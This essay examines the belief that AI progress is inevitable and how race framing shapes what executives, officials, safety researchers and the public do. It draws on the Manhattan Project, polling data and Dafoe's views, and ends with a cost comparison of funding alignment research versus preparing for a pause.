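The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen accepted that technology may not drive history, but thought that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes them and gives the atomic bomb as an example of how a warning can start a race. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible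 and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The letter led to the Manhattan Project, which aimed to get the bomb before Germany did, though Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission less than a year earlier. But the project continued after its original reason had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up, and nearly all his colleagues stayed. The Soviet Union had only a small programme during the war and expanded it enormously after Hiroshima. So an effort to beat Germany, which was hardly competing, helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union.

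Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, applied this concern to AI. They assessed the dangers of both talking about a race and actually having one, including developers neglecting safety and a greater risk of conflict between countries. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They didn't claim that the race was imaginary. Companies were already competing for a small number of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

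The speed at which companies are building AI is evidence of what their leaders believe, but it doesn't show that going fast is in their interest. People who see others racing may still conclude that it is. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies with the example of chess champions who play aggressively in a room where all the prizes are for checkers, and so have no good reason to play chess.

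### Executives, officials and safety researchers

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti describes how the belief affects three groups. One is company executives, who think that superintelligence is coming soon whatever they do, so they had better build it first and build it well. Sam Altman reasoned this way in May 2015, when he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Seven years later, the success of ChatGPT alarmed Google, which hurried to release its own chatbot.

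Altman's prediction helped create the competition it described, but this wasn't purely a case of a false belief coming true. The prediction probably affected the timing more than the outcome, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and Google's own researchers invented the transformer.

National security officials conclude instead that their country has to win. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes a congressional hearing at which Representative John Moolenaar said it was essential to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that governments are wrong to treat AI like weapons that inspectors can count and limit, because countries are competing over computing power, chip factories and skilled people. But supporters of a pause want inspectors to count computing power and chip factories. An official who accepts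 the institute's argument is unlikely to fund research into whether inspectors could do so.

Chinese officials and researchers also hear what Americans say about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended a conference in Shanghai in 2025, just as the Trump administration published its AI plan. Sacks heard a Chinese participant tell a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a single remark, but it describes a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which American talk of a race was weakening the people in China most likely to help avoid one.

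Borretti's third group is AI safety researchers. He thinks most of them consider superintelligence both inevitable and wonderful if it goes well, so they look for a way to make it safe and never ask whether to prevent it. He says it is rational to keep hoping that an apparently impossible problem has a solution if the only alternative is certain death. His example is a world where AI does every job and the state supports everyone with taxes on AI companies. People ask why the state would keep paying citizens who can neither strike nor rebel. Researchers who take superintelligence for granted answer that society will need good laws and institutions, while Borretti thinks the only solution is not to build superintelligence.

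Borretti's description doesn't fit all safety researchers. As an example, he quotes Nate Soares, who writes that aligned superintelligence is humanity's best hope of filling the universe with flourishing. But Soares also wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he leads, drafted the treaty for a halt that could last decades. Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* gives Borretti better support. After a twelve-week course on AI safety, Sharpe found that certain circles treated AGI as inevitable and discussed only when it would arrive, how disruptive it would be and whether anyone could align it.

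### Who gains from the claim?

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot in the 1960s, called belief in inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". He meant that, like the excuse that someone else would do it, this belief relieves people of responsibility for what they build. L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and morality, quotes him in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*. Sacasas finds it odd that people who say AI is inevitable use so much money and power to make sure of it, which he calls *manufactured inevitability*. For example, software companies add AI features that nobody requested, and Purdue University has made competence in AI a condition of graduating.

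Those efforts don't prove that the people behind them are insincere. Someone can believe that AI will spread anyway and still spend money to make it spread sooner or to profit from it. Lobbying against regulation is harder to reconcile with a belief that nothing can stop AI, because if a law couldn't slow AI down, there would be little reason to oppose it on the grounds that it would.

Companies also profit from talk of a race. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the "AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract three years earlier, according to Transformer. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would let China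 take the lead. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

However, a claim isn't false just because the speaker benefits from it. A company that sells flood barriers wants people to believe that the river will rise, and it may rise anyway. Sceptics have interests too. Transformer acknowledges that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, and the National Institute for Public Policy thinks China would gain most if everybody else slowed down. Since both sides have interests, those interests alone can't show whether AI can be stopped.

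When a speaker stands to gain from a claim, there is good reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on their word. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman's claim about China could have been true even if he made it to get funding, so the official needed evidence about China to judge it.

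People who agree that there is a race also draw opposite conclusions about policy. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) summarises a paper in which Anthropic argues for closing gaps in American chip controls. It predicts that this could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a closer race would weaken safety standards. Nvidia, which makes money by selling chips abroad, says America wins by sharing its technology. A commentary in Lawfare questions whether either kind of lead would last, because rivals quickly copy advances in AI and a country that hurries ahead often speeds up its competitors.

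### What the public wants and what it expects

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens about AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that about two in three thought the government had done too little to rein in AI, with hardly any difference between Democrats and Republicans. But some of them may have been thinking of privacy or jobs, and people can want more regulation without wanting slower progress.

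Other pollsters have asked about speed more directly. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or should never exist. The institute campaigns for a ban, but the Associated Press and NORC do not, and most people in their October 2026 poll also thought AI was developing too fast. Support for slowing AI predates the incidents of 2026. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that it was already widespread in surveys from 2023.

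Pollsters ask what people want far more often than what they think possible. A person can want AI to slow down and still expect it not to. In interviews for *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, family caregivers and hospice staff said AI would inevitably affect society, which pleased some and frightened others. The study was small and the participants were talking about AI in general, so it is weak evidence of whether the public thinks governments could prevent superintelligence. If many people privately want a slowdown but assume it is hopeless, politicians will hear less demand for one than exists.

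Messages about AI can change how much regulation people want. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic and reduced their support for regulation. To test the effect of calling AI inevitable, a study would instead tell some participants that nobody can stop it.

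In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), the psychologists Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told people that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Compared with a comparison group, participants liked the change more if they read that it would definitely happen, and less if they read that there was a small chance politicians would reject it. If people respond to AI in the same way, calling it certain would weaken opposition to it, while calling it likely might strengthen that opposition. But superintelligence could do far more harm than a speed limit, so people may be less willing to accept it.

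Deterministic language doesn't always make people passive, either. *Technology and Society* criticises Bernie Sanders for a 2025 video in which he talked about AI as an outside force acting on society. Yet Sanders has a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence.

### Dafoe's advice to campaigners

Allan Dafoe gives a good reason to be careful about telling people that nothing is inevitable. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes critics who say that treating AGI as certain deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something different. He replies that people who want to shape history need more than a "naive model of what's possible", and that they should put their energy where it will have a lasting effect rather than where the system will fully counteract it.

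He rejects the idea that history is simply the sum of what everyone tries to do. For example, Germany and Japan suffered terrible destruction in the Second World War, yet their economies returned to their earlier growth paths in less than a decade. Similarly, if someone campaigned successfully to close a single AI laboratory, its researchers and chips might go to its competitors.

Dafoe works at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if campaigners gave up trying to stop AI, but he developed his theory as a doctoral student, long before he joined the company. He also thinks the ideas and character of a few people matter enormously at turning points in history, and says he joined partly to advise DeepMind's founders. That reasoning suits his employer, but a campaigner could use it to justify trying to influence presidents and legislators instead.

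His advice doesn't rule out working for a pause. On his own theory, most resistance comes from competition, so a campaign for rules that bind every competitor may meet less resistance than a campaign against one company. It will still meet some. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's safety-testing bill in September 2024, after companies and investors had lobbied against it. A year later he signed a narrower disclosure law, which gave campaigners less than they wanted but was politically feasible in the state.

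### Which mistake costs more?

People can wrongly believe that a pause is possible or wrongly believe that it isn't, and both mistakes are harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A foundation could spend its whole budget on alignment research and reduce the risk to 15%. Or it could spend a fifth of the budget on preparing for a pause. With less money for alignment, the risk would fall only to 15.5%, but if a pause then happened, it would halve that risk.

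| How the foundation spends its budget | Risk if a pause is impossible | Risk if preparation has a 30% chance of bringing about a pause |
|---|---|---|
| All on alignment | 15% | 15% |
| Four-fifths on alignment, one-fifth on preparing a pause | 15.5% | 13.2% |

Preparing for a pause that can never happen would add half a percentage point to the risk, while wrongly assuming that a pause is impossible would mean missing a reduction of 1.8 points. Preparation is worthwhile if it has more than about a 6.5% chance of success, so the foundation can have good reason to fund it even if it thinks a pause is unlikely. Dafoe's warning applies most strongly to spending everything on a hopeless campaign, which would leave the risk at 20%, five points higher than it could have been.

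A government makes a more dangerous mistake if it stops alone because it wrongly expects its rivals to stop too. Conditional treaties and inspections would reduce this danger.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily people discover them. When a campaign for a pause fails, its supporters can see that and try something else. People who never try because they think a pause is impossible don't find out whether they were right.

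Failed attempts to slow AI can also make later ones harder. Sharpe credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the argument that a pause which achieves nothing will make the public less willing to support another. The record so far gives this worry only limited support. Three years after the 2023 open letter failed, employees of frontier companies still called for the means to slow down. But the letter never led to a pause, so we don't yet know how the public would react to one that achieved nothing.

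Sharpe thought in 2025, partly for Shulman's reasons, that a full pause was neither feasible nor quite justified yet. He wanted governments to agree in advance which warning signs would justify one and how they would respond.
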